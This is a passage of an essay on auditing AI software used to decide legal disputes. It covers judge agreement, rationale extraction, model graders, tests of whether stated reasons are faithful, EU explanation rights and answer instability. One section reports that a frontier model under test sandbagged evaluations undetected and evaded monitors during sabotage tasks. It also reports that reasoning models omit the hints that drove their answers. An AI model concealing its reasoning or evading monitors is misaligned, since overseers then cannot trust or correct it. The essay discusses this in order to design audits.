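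Raina and colleagues describe the reasoning as complete in structure but shallow in substance. The students' scores are higher than that description suggests, but the individual opinions are better evidence. *Tergek v Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Using the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote that the material "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. If that was its conclusion, it should have found a violation and stopped, but it went on to the next step. It had also given weight to a Turkish court's decision, which the country's Constitutional Court had overturned.

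At the last step, GPT-5.4 missed a practical point that decided the case. The human rights court accepted that photocopies differ from published books, because prison staff would have to search large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. The comparison on lawfulness was unfair to the model. The court found a legal basis partly because the parties did not dispute it, and the model did not have their submissions.

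Across the 60 assessments that the students marked, the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.08 with the accuracy of the prediction. The average reasoning score was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for judging the reasoning. Their results support this, but don't show that better reasoning has no effect on accuracy.

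One reason is the size of the sample. Even if the 60 assessments were independent, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.18 and 0.33, and they are less than independent because they cover only 22 cases. Another is that the students often disagreed about the exact score. They were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, and alpha was only 0.09. If alpha is a fair guide to how reliable one student's scores are, the average of three has a reliability of

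3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Unreliable scores weaken a correlation. Here they would multiply it by about 0.48, the square root of this figure, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24. This study could not distinguish 0.24 from 0.08.

GPT-5.4's accuracy suggests that it predicted a violation almost every time. If so, almost all its correct predictions were cases in which the court found a violation, and the correlation would mostly show whether the model wrote better about those cases than about others. A fairer test would have equal numbers of cases with and without violations. About half of these judgments could also have been in GPT-5.4's training data.

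### Passages that influenced the machine but not the lawyer

Some systems give results without reasons for an auditor to assess. For these systems, researchers have developed rationale extraction techniques, which pick out the words in a file that most influenced the result. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two such techniques on LEGAL-BERT, a small language model that classifies legal text. Their version of the model read the facts of human rights cases and predicted whether the court had found a violation.

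They first measured how much the extracted words mattered to the model. Suppose a similar program gives Reyes a 90 per cent chance of winning based on the complete file, 85 per cent based on the extracted words alone, and 40 per cent based on everything else. The extract preserves nearly all of the prediction, and removing it lowers his chance by 50 points, so these words probably drove the result. On scales where higher is better, the stronger technique scored 0.61 for preserving the prediction and 0.78 for the effect of removal, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words.

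A legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether each case's extracts supported that finding and whether they were enough to reach it. The stronger technique's extracts met neither test in seven cases, and the other technique's met neither in nine. Many extracts were scraps such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates. A second expert had marked passages in the same ten cases by hand, mostly choosing whole paragraphs that told the story in order.

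The scraps may have appeared because the model relied on patterns with no legal meaning, or because the extraction techniques cut up meaningful sentences that the model had used. The study's results cannot easily separate these explanations, and its technical measures give conflicting results about which technique works better. The first explanation is certainly possible. In an older collection of the court's cases, Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" deserved the label. Most of the others were complaints that the court had refused to examine. A model trained on that collection could score well by learning to recognise inadmissible complaints.

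The expert's verdict is less reliable than the study's title suggests. One expert reviewed only ten cases and could probably tell which extracts came from a machine, because the machine's extracts were all in lower case and contained placeholder marks. LEGAL-BERT is also much older and simpler than the language models that now draft awards. Still, the machine extracts printed in the study are so incoherent that a second reader would be unlikely to find them persuasive.

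Lawyers also disagree about which facts support a result. Namazov and colleagues had four experts work through twelve pilot decisions to agree on guidelines, including what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. When the four later labelled individual extracts, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. Raina and colleagues, citing Xu and colleagues (2023), name subjectivity as one reason a sound assessment may reach a different result from the court.

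Agreement on reasons has a limit, just as agreement on outcomes does. Before comparing software with an arbitrator, the auditor should have two arbitrators independently mark the facts they rely on. If their lists overlap with an F1 of 0.55, software that scores 0.53 against either of them agrees with that arbitrator about as well as the other one does. If the two arbitrators reach 0.85, a score of 0.53 is poor.

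### Model graders of legal reasoning

Having lawyers mark opinions is slow and expensive. The experts in the extraction study spent about an hour on each decision, and Namazov and colleagues put the cost of their small evaluation at thousands of euros. The obvious way to save time and money is to use a model grader, a language model that scores texts written by other models.

Raina and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as graders. The graders matched the students 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether a step was present, and ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order. They did much worse at judging how well the model had reasoned in a particular case, where their scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The graders still agreed with one another much more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09.

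Raina and colleagues infer that the graders share a pattern of their own and do not track human judgment. Such a pattern could mislead an auditor, because three matching scores look like independent confirmation. But the inference is stronger than the data allow. The students' average is so noisy that, by the rough calculation above, even a perfect grader would correlate with it at only about 0.48, which makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 more respectable. The graders' agreement with one another also nearly disappeared when they judged whether an assessment was concise. Their alpha there was 0.08, and the students' was 0.11.

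Namazov and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models in the extraction study. They asked Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 whether the extracts were enough to show a violation. When given polished examples of the expert's answers, Mixtral and Gemma agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.87), but their kappas with the expert were 0.19 and 0.21. With only 30 sets of extracts, the true values of these last two kappas could easily be zero or above 0.5.

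The graders may be weakest on the step that matters most, proportionality, in which the court weighs the competing interests. The students found the most serious problems there. According to Raina and colleagues, the graders were too generous on that step, and they gave two of the three sets of instructions their lowest marks on the legitimate-aim step instead. An auditor can reasonably use a model grader to check that an opinion covers every required step, and save her lawyers' time for judging how well it weighs the interests. She should also have lawyers mark a random sample of the opinions that the grader passed, because reviewing only the failures would never reveal that the grader is too lenient.

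### Blind comparison of whole opinions

Marking schemes reward an opinion for resembling the one the court wrote, but a good judge might have reasoned differently. A blind comparison avoids this problem by asking readers which opinions are better without telling them which were written by people and which by machines. Volokh's "Chief Justice Robots" proposes a test of persuasiveness that relies on such a comparison.

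*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) made this comparison on a small scale. Five language models and a lawyer with one year's experience each drafted a judgment in a dispute over insects in a hotel drink. Advanced law students rated the drafts for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, in random order and without knowing that one author was human. Claude 3 came first on all three measures, and the lawyer came last on accuracy and comprehensiveness.

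The students also guessed who had written each draft. About 52 per cent thought a human had written Claude 3's draft, compared with 24 per cent for the lawyer's. The students therefore could not reliably identify the human draft, so a preference for human authors cannot explain the scores.

The study is weak evidence that Claude 3 would make a good judge. The human it competed against had never been a judge, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. The students may also have rewarded length and polish, since they complained that the human judgment lacked detail. A more serious problem appeared in another part of the study, where the same models had to find relevant Indian cases. A manual check showed that every case they produced was invented or irrelevant to the facts. Yet one student praised Claude 3's judgment because it "accurately recalls case law and applies it correctly". Hemrajani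 does not report whether the cases in that judgment were real, and readers cannot tell without looking up the citations.

An auditor who runs a blind comparison should therefore have someone verify every citation first and set the same length limit for all authors. She can also test the readers by including an opinion in which she has deliberately misdescribed a precedent. If most readers rate it highly, their preferences are evidence about style and only weak evidence about legal quality.

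### Reasons of the right kind

Every method so far compares what a system writes or responds to with what a judge writes or responds to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that software would fail as a judge even if it matched human judges perfectly on all of these comparisons. He imagines a "syntax monster" that knows the statistical patterns in existing texts well enough to write, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain arrangements of characters in the parties' papers tend to go with certain arrangements in judgments. This explains how the order came about but does not justify it.

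His argument, which does not assume that machines lack consciousness or cannot understand language, has four steps:

1. A legal decision should rest on a reason of the kind that could justify it, even if that reason turns out to be a bad one.
2. AI systems of the present type reach their outputs through correlations, and better data or more computing power will not change that.
3. A correlation is not a reason of the required kind.
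4. Their decisions therefore lack a proper basis, even when nobody can tell them apart from a good judge's.

Volokh would reject the first step. He asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, and says he has carefully avoided requiring it to explain how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that anyone could write a justification for the monster's order afterwards, and the order would still rest on patterns of characters. He adds that many disputes have no single right answer in advance, and that the result in those cases is acceptable partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. A human judge could supply the missing reasons by deciding the case from scratch, but that would make the software unnecessary.

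The second step seems more vulnerable. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers the objection that human judges are also physical mechanisms, whose decisions come from neurons firing. He answers that a judge's reasons exist at the higher level of conscious reasoning, which a description of her neurons leaves out. A critic can say something similar about software. Suppose that a system awards money for extra work exactly when the owner led the builder to believe that she would not enforce the writing clause, whatever words she used and however unusual the circumstances. Saying that the system applies the doctrine of waiver would then describe it far better than any list of correlations between words, even though its developer trained it only on such correlations.

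Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not accept the parallel, because he thinks the statistical process is already the higher level in a machine, with only electrical activity below it. But the critic is disputing whether a trained system contains anything better described as following a rule. The syntax monster cannot settle this, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can only match patterns.

Auditors can test whether software follows a legal reason or only a familiar pattern by using cases in which the two lead to opposite results. Suppose that in past disputes the builders who telephoned first nearly always won, because the owners nearly always agreed to the work. The auditor writes files in which the builder telephoned and the owner said no. Software that has only learned to link telephone calls with success will award the money, while software that responds to waiver will refuse. Bench-Capon's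 first networks failed a test of this type, because they granted benefits to claimants who were ineligible only because of their age. One clear failure is strong evidence that a system has not learned the rule. Passing many varied tests makes it more plausible that the system follows the rule but never proves it, since a more complicated pattern could produce the same answers.

No result of this kind would satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who says the objection would stand even if the system's decisions were all correct and people could easily see the basis for them. On that reading, the dispute is about what a court owes the people who appear before it, and software tests cannot resolve it.

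Evidence about human judges still matters because he defends them on the ground that they decide for reasons. The judges in the war-crimes appeal wrote mainly about precedent and policy, but the general's character apparently influenced them more. If that is common, courts offer less of the reasoned judgment he values than their written opinions suggest. He answers that showing judges to be deficient would discredit human judging without justifying the use of AI. That is correct, but if judges also lack this virtue, it gives a court no reason to prefer them to AI.

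He finds one version of this objection powerful, which is that juries decide serious cases without giving reasons, and few people regard their verdicts as invalid. One of his tentative answers is that juries decide questions of fact, and only questions of law need a justifying reason. If he is right, his own objection would not rule out software finding that the beams were rotten or that the telephone call took place. It would apply only when the software decided whether Hill's words had waived the clause.

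## How much explanation people need to predict and check the system

Even a large audit compares the software with judges on only a small share of the files it will eventually decide. A reviewer, who might be an auditor, an appeal judge or a lawyer advising a builder, therefore has to predict where the software's decisions will differ from judges' in untested cases. What does she need to know about the software to do that?

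### Seven levels of explanation

Explanations of a decision differ in kind as well as in length. Here is what a reviewer might receive after the software awards Reyes his $6,000:

| Level | In Reyes's case | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $6,000 to Reyes | Whether a judge would award the same on this file |
| Written reasons | Hill waived the writing clause on the telephone | Whether the law recognises this ground and the file supports it |
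| Weights on factors | The call counted most, the email a little, the photographs not at all | Whether anything counted that should not have |
| Counterfactuals | Without the call, the award would be $0 | Whether the decision depends on the facts that the reasons name |
| Precedents followed and distinguished | Like a case in which the owner said "go ahead", unlike one in which she said "send me a price" | Whether the system treats like cases alike, and roughly where it draws the line |
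| General policy | An owner waives the clause if she knows that extra work is needed and tells the builder to do it | What the system should do with a file it has never seen |
| Access to internals | The trained model, with permission to run it | Any of the above, by experiment |

The levels lower in the table are not always more useful. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can predict from reading them how it will treat a waiver. Access to the model is valuable mainly because the reviewer can run her own files through it.

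Weights are most helpful when the system works by adding them up. Suppose a program gives a claim 3 points for a telephone call and 1 for an email of thanks, subtracts 2 for a writing clause, and awards the money if the total is above zero. Reyes scores 2. Without the call he would score −1 and lose, and without the email he would score 1 and still win. The three weights fully describe the program's policy, so anyone who has them can work out the result in every file. A language model has no such formula. The call might matter a great deal when the contract has a writing clause and not at all when it has none, so a list of weights describes either one file or an average over many, and may mislead a reviewer about the next file.

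A list of counterfactuals that each change one fact in a file cannot show that two facts are substitutes for each other. If the file contains ten facts that could each be true or false, there are ten ways to change one fact, 45 ways to change two, and 1,024 versions in all. The list covers ten of these versions.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, observe that understanding a program's reasoning often requires some sense of how its conclusion would change with the facts. Because this is easy to see in a decision tree but hard to see in a deep neural network, some researchers train a tree to imitate the network and then explain the tree. An auditor who relies on the tree could miss cases where the software disagrees with judges. If the software departs from judges in 5 per cent of files, the tree could misdescribe the software in exactly those files. It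 would then describe the software correctly in 95 per cent of files but show no disagreement with judges.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites a factor that made no difference or leaves out one that did.

To look for omissions, the auditor changes a factor that the reasons do not mention and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose she takes 100 claims by family building firms and makes a copy of each in which the builder is a national chain. The software decides both versions, and its reasons never mention the builder's size. The outcome differs in 12 pairs, and the chain does worse in 11 of them.

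She can't attribute all 12 changed outcomes to the builder's size, because a language model may answer the same file differently each time. She runs the original files twice and finds that 4 outcomes change even though the files are identical. But random changes should favour the chains about as often as they hurt them, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would arise by chance in fewer than one audit in a hundred. So the written reasons are unfaithful in at least some of these files, even if the law in them is sound.

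Checking for factors that made no difference takes more care than deleting the cited fact. Two invented programs both write that Hill waived the clause on the telephone:

| File | First program awards | Second program awards |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Without the call | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Without the email | $0 | $6,000 |
| Without either | $0 | $0 |

An auditor who deleted only the call would conclude that it did not matter to either program. That is correct for the first program, so its stated reasons, which cite the call, are false. For the second program, the call and the email were each sufficient, so its reasons are incomplete because they cite only the call. That is much less troubling than giving false reasons, and many human judges' opinions are incomplete in the same way.

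Most of the evidence on how language models perform in such tests concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether this text accurately records how a model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

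Both models are now old, and exam questions are simpler than case files, but case files are full of similar hints. A letter in which Hill's insurer calls the claim plainly hopeless is not a legal reason to refuse it, and an auditor would want to know whether the letter influenced the award.

A newer model can be harder to monitor than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra that September, reports this of Astra's chain of thought compared with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

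OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Nothing here suggests that software drafting awards would conceal its grounds without being told to. However, a vendor who wanted to pass an audit could give the model similar instructions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. For an adjudicator, one such technique already exists, which is to change the facts of a file.

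Model design could reduce how much reasoning there is to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until no human could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping the chain of thought readable.

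A court that buys access to a commercial model may never see its chain of thought. In their study of human rights cases, Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's internal reasoning averaged 1,700 to 3,550 words or word fragments, depending on its instructions, and was longer than its visible assessment. OpenAI charged for this text but released only a short summary, which was empty in 7 to 50 per cent of cases. Raina and colleagues therefore marked only the final assessment and likened the hidden text to a court's private deliberations.

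### Do judges explain themselves any better?

Defenders of the software can reply that judges also deliberate in private, and that their opinions may justify a result they reached on other grounds. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. They think software should explain a decision in the terms people use to justify their actions, and that nobody should normally demand an account of the software's inner workings.

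The war-crimes appeal supports them. The judges' opinions would have failed the test for omitted factors, because the general's character influenced the decisions more than the opinions suggested.

A court cannot reject software merely because the reasons it gives might not record how it reached a decision, since courts routinely accept such reasons from judges. But the two kinds of reasons differ in several ways, so a reviewer may not be able to rely on them equally.

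One advantage of reviewing a human arbitrator is that the reviewer already knows a good deal about how people think. When she reads the arbitrator's finding that Hill waived the clause by telephone, she can assume that he would have said the same about a video call, and would have decided otherwise if Hill had been discussing a different building. She can't safely assume this about software. The advantage is smaller than lawyers tend to believe, since the law professors who forecast the result of the war-crimes appeal got it wrong.

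An opinion also commits the judge who writes it. If she holds in March that "do whatever the roof needs" waives a writing clause, lawyers will quote that to her in April, and she will have to follow it or explain why the new case is different. Software carries nothing over from one case to the next unless its developer arranges it. The auditor can test whether the system follows its own earlier awards by adding one to a new file.

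A program's hidden habits can also affect more people than a single judge's. Suppose that one judge in a court of 50 has a prejudice that makes a tenth of her claimants lose cases they would otherwise have won. If the judges have equal caseloads, her prejudice harms 0.2 per cent of the court's claimants. The same prejudice in a program that decides every claim would harm 10 per cent.

The last difference favours the software, because an auditor can give it two versions of the same case, while a judge would notice the change. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan making this point about testing for racial bias. It is a good reason to ask more of the software than of judges, whether or not judges are transparent, because the software can easily meet a standard that judges cannot meet at all.

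Zerilli and colleagues' proposal therefore suits Hill better than it suits the auditor. Hill wants to know why she lost and whether to appeal, so she needs an explanation in ordinary terms. The auditor needs one too, but it isn't enough for her, because a fluent explanation in ordinary terms may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

### Predicting the decisions on fifty altered files

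Simulatability is how well a person who has read a system's explanations can predict its decisions on other cases. It measures what the reader has learned, regardless of how convincing or dull the explanations were.

In a hypothetical test, an auditor collects 50 disputes over payment for extra building work and changes one or two facts in each. The software decides whether to award payment in each altered case. Two groups of lawyers study 30 of the software's earlier decisions. The first group sees the files and the outcomes, and the second also sees the explanations. Both groups then predict what the software decided in the 50 altered cases. The first group gets 38 right and the second gets 45.

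If the software awarded the money in 35 of the files, someone who predicted an award every time would have got 35 right, only three fewer than the first group's 38. In that case, the first group had learned little from the outcomes. The second group's gain of seven files could also be due to chance. Suppose that only the second group was right about nine files and only the first group about two. If explanations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 15. The auditor would want more files, and several groups of lawyers, before relying on the result.

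She then has a panel of judges decide the same altered files. Each comes from a different dispute, so the judges can read all 50 without noticing what she changed. The software matches the panel's majority in 40 files and departs from it in 10:

| | Right where the software matched judges (40 files) | Right where it departed (10 files) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers without explanations | 36 | 2 | 38 |
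| Lawyers with explanations | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Always predicting the judges' answer | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The last row shows the results for someone who knows nothing about the software and simply predicts what judges would do. This person does better than the lawyers who had no explanations but never foresees a departure, which is what the auditor most wants to know about. Explanations help the lawyers foresee departures, raising the number from two to seven (middle column).

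The explanations also made the lawyers' predictions of departures more reliable. In a yes-or-no case, a wrong prediction in the first column means the lawyers expected a departure that did not happen. The second group therefore predicted nine departures and was right about seven, while the first group predicted six and was right about two. A different set of explanations could have produced the same total of 45 correct predictions with all 40 matches but only five departures, so an auditor should report the two columns separately. She should also examine the three departures the second group missed to find out what the explanations left out.

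The same test can settle part of the argument about double standards. The lawyers read 30 opinions by one judge and then predict her decisions on the 50 altered files. If they get 41 right, the software is more predictable than the judge, and a critic has little basis for complaining that lawyers learn less from its explanations than from hers. If they get 48 right, the complaint is justified.

A system can be predictable and still judge badly. People can perfectly predict a program that grants every claim, for example, without needing any explanation. Unfaithful explanations can also help people predict decisions for a time, so the altered files have to include cases in which a legal reason and a familiar pattern would lead to different decisions, such as one where the owner said no in a telephone call. Otherwise, explanations that merely sound legal will score well on the test.

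Outcomes and written reasons from past cases are a poor basis for predicting where the system will depart from human judges, because lawyers will fill the gaps with their own sense of what a judge would do. A statement of the system's general policy should help more, since it can include the points where the system differs from judges. But a policy that refers to an owner who "knows that extra work is needed" doesn't define what counts as knowing. Counterfactuals and distinguished precedents from borderline cases can show that. The reviewer must also be able to run some files of her own choosing, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the system follows the stated policy.

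### Feeling that a decision was fair

People who lose a case may be content with much less explanation. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how fair members of the US public think algorithmic decisions are. In the first, 1,710 people each read a short story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was "interpretable". Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

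| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable instead of not | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Interpretability raised the ratings of human judges and algorithms by about the same amount. In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to 0.58, the same amount by which using an algorithm lowered ratings. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human judge who offered neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting", though a human judge who offered both would still be rated higher.

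They also estimated that 29 per cent of the penalty came from a belief that algorithms are less accurate and 27 per cent from a belief that they are less thorough. Doubts that the algorithm understood John accounted for 12 per cent, and doubts that he had a chance to put his case accounted for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify, although the ranking is plausible.

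For an audit, the wording of the story matters more than the ratings. In the interpretable version, participants read that the decision followed a flowchart, that the reasoning was easy to understand, and that somebody else could replicate it to see how changing a factor would affect the result. They never saw the flowchart, so they could not replicate the reasoning themselves. In the other version, participants read that nobody could describe the process in simple terms. Both versions described the reasoning as rigorous. The experiments therefore measured the effect of being told that an explanation exists, and a false claim that one exists would presumably have raised the ratings just as much.

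Fairness ratings still matter. As Chen and colleagues note, people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and a court that nobody trusts has a serious problem. But a well-written letter could raise a court's ratings without helping any reader predict the next decision. An auditor should therefore ask the same readers to rate fairness and to predict decisions on altered files. If the explanation raises the rating while the prediction score stays at 38 out of 50, it has reassured readers without giving them anything they can check.

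### What European law lets people demand

Two European laws give people a right to an explanation. Under one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

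A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's software rated her a bad risk. The judgment, available on BAILII, a free database of case law, describes how little she could learn about why. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied even indicated that her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who was scored needed much more information: the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

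The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

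The company also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The phrase "actually applied" helps an auditor because it requires the explanation to be faithful. A company that gives a clear account of a method it did not use has broken the law. But the Court did not say that the customer must receive enough information to verify the account herself. A single counterfactual about her own file would not let her do so, because it might be true of her case and reveal nothing about anyone else's.

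The information the Court rejected as useless to a customer would be very useful to an auditor. With the formula and the values for each factor, she could calculate the result in any file, and with a year of other people's scores, she could check whether the company applied the formula consistently. The judgment's guidance on informing a litigant is sensible, but an auditor who accepted only that information would learn too little.

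The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, an award that an arbitrator signs without much thought might qualify, but one that she has seriously reconsidered probably would not.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives a person the right to ask for an explanation when a decision about her is based on output from a "high-risk" AI system, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then learn what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include helping courts to interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, as well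 as similar uses in arbitration.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, at least formally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing it were late. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a data protection think tank, the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

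Under Article 113 of the amended EU AI Act, the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the duties that go with them, apply to the uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027. A litigant can argue that she already has a right to an explanation because Article 86 is in force and Annex III lists the court's software, but the court can answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Both readings are reasonable, so she can't count on the right before that date.

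Even then, Article 86 would not be enough for an audit. A court could probably comply by describing the software's role and sending the litigant its written reasons. The article does not require a counterfactual, a statement of general policy or a test of whether the reasons reflect how the decision was actually made. Litigants could learn more from both rights by pooling their explanations. If a builders' association collected 500 of them, it could look for pairs of similar claims with different results and ask what explained the difference. But it would have only the cases of people who asked for an explanation, and it could not alter a file and run it through the system to see whether the result changed.

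An auditor is better off relying on the powers of a public authority. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work, including material that a company would not send to a customer. A court that buys its software can get similar access by contract, and should negotiate it before signing, because the vendor has little reason to agree afterwards.

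## Whether results survive new wording, skilled advocates and new model versions

Even an auditor with full access to a court's software tests one model, under one set of instructions, on one set of files. A month later the court may reword the instructions, builders may hire better lawyers, or the vendor may replace the model. To find out whether the agreement rate she measured would hold, she first needs to rerun the same test unaltered and count how many decisions change. She then varies the instructions, the quality of the legal arguments and the model one at a time, and counts the changed decisions each time.

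### The same dispute twenty times

A language model can give different answers to the same legal question even when its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, is zero. Many users expect identical answers at zero because the model should then always take the most probable word. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and put each to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on different runs in 10.6 per cent of the disputes, GPT-4o in 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4 per cent. One possible cause is that cloud services spread the calculation over different machines, which round numbers slightly differently.

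These percentages overstate how often a second run would change a litigant's result. A dispute counted as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers agreed, in which case two runs picked at random would differ only one time in ten. The disputes were also hard enough to divide appeal judges. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them, and the answers differed only in how much weight they gave the arguments.

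Individual judges also vary from one occasion to the next, but a court can run software several times on each file and send a judge the files on which the results differ. Forcing the software to give the same result every time is a worse solution. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of model graders, found that a model agreed less with people when it was made to always give the same score.

### Nine ways to ask one question

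After a US judge asked a model whether installing a trampoline was "landscaping", researchers began testing how much such answers depend on the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance claims and asked whether ordinary English speakers would understand the policy to cover the loss. They worded each question in nine ways. Some versions asked for "yes or no", others asked for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policy covered the claim. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same answer under every wording.

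GPT-4 did best, but it gave the same answer under all nine wordings for only five of the 138 claims. Someone free to choose the wording could therefore have obtained either answer on the other 133. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which an interested party rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer.

A court's software would probably do better than this. One of the nine wordings asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which confuses people too, and GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 claims. The researchers also deliberately chose models, all now old, with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the law professor Jonathan Choi tested only five questions but generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, and also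 found considerable sensitivity to wording.

The study compared GPT-4 with more than 1,300 members of the public, who are an appropriate benchmark for a question about ordinary meaning but not for one about waiver. GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-or-no question predicted the majority view on 83 per cent of claims, after the researchers chose the cut-off that best fit the human answers. Answering "covered" every time would have been right on 61 per cent.

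Prompt shopping is mainly a risk in the audit, because litigants don't normally write the question the court gives the adjudicator. A vendor who tries 50 sets of instructions and submits the one that agrees best with the judges will get an inflated agreement rate. The auditor should choose the final instructions before she sees any scores, then run a sample of files under several reasonable paraphrases and report the lowest agreement rate as well as the average.

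### Which evidence comes last

The order in which evidence is presented should not affect the decision. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* using six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came last. In half of the trials, chosen at random, they also asked for an interim rating after the first passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each gave 720 final ratings of guilt, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The human ratings used for comparison came from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

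| | Innocence last | Guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

The last passage influenced people and both models, but it moved GPT-5.2 only about a third as much as it moved people. This difference from the human benchmark is an improvement, because no law gives extra weight to whatever the decider reads last. The table pools judges with the other participants, so it cannot show how GPT-5.2 compares with judges alone, although the earlier research found that judges were also susceptible. The test is also limited because the models had to answer with only a number, whereas an automated adjudicator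 would write out its findings.

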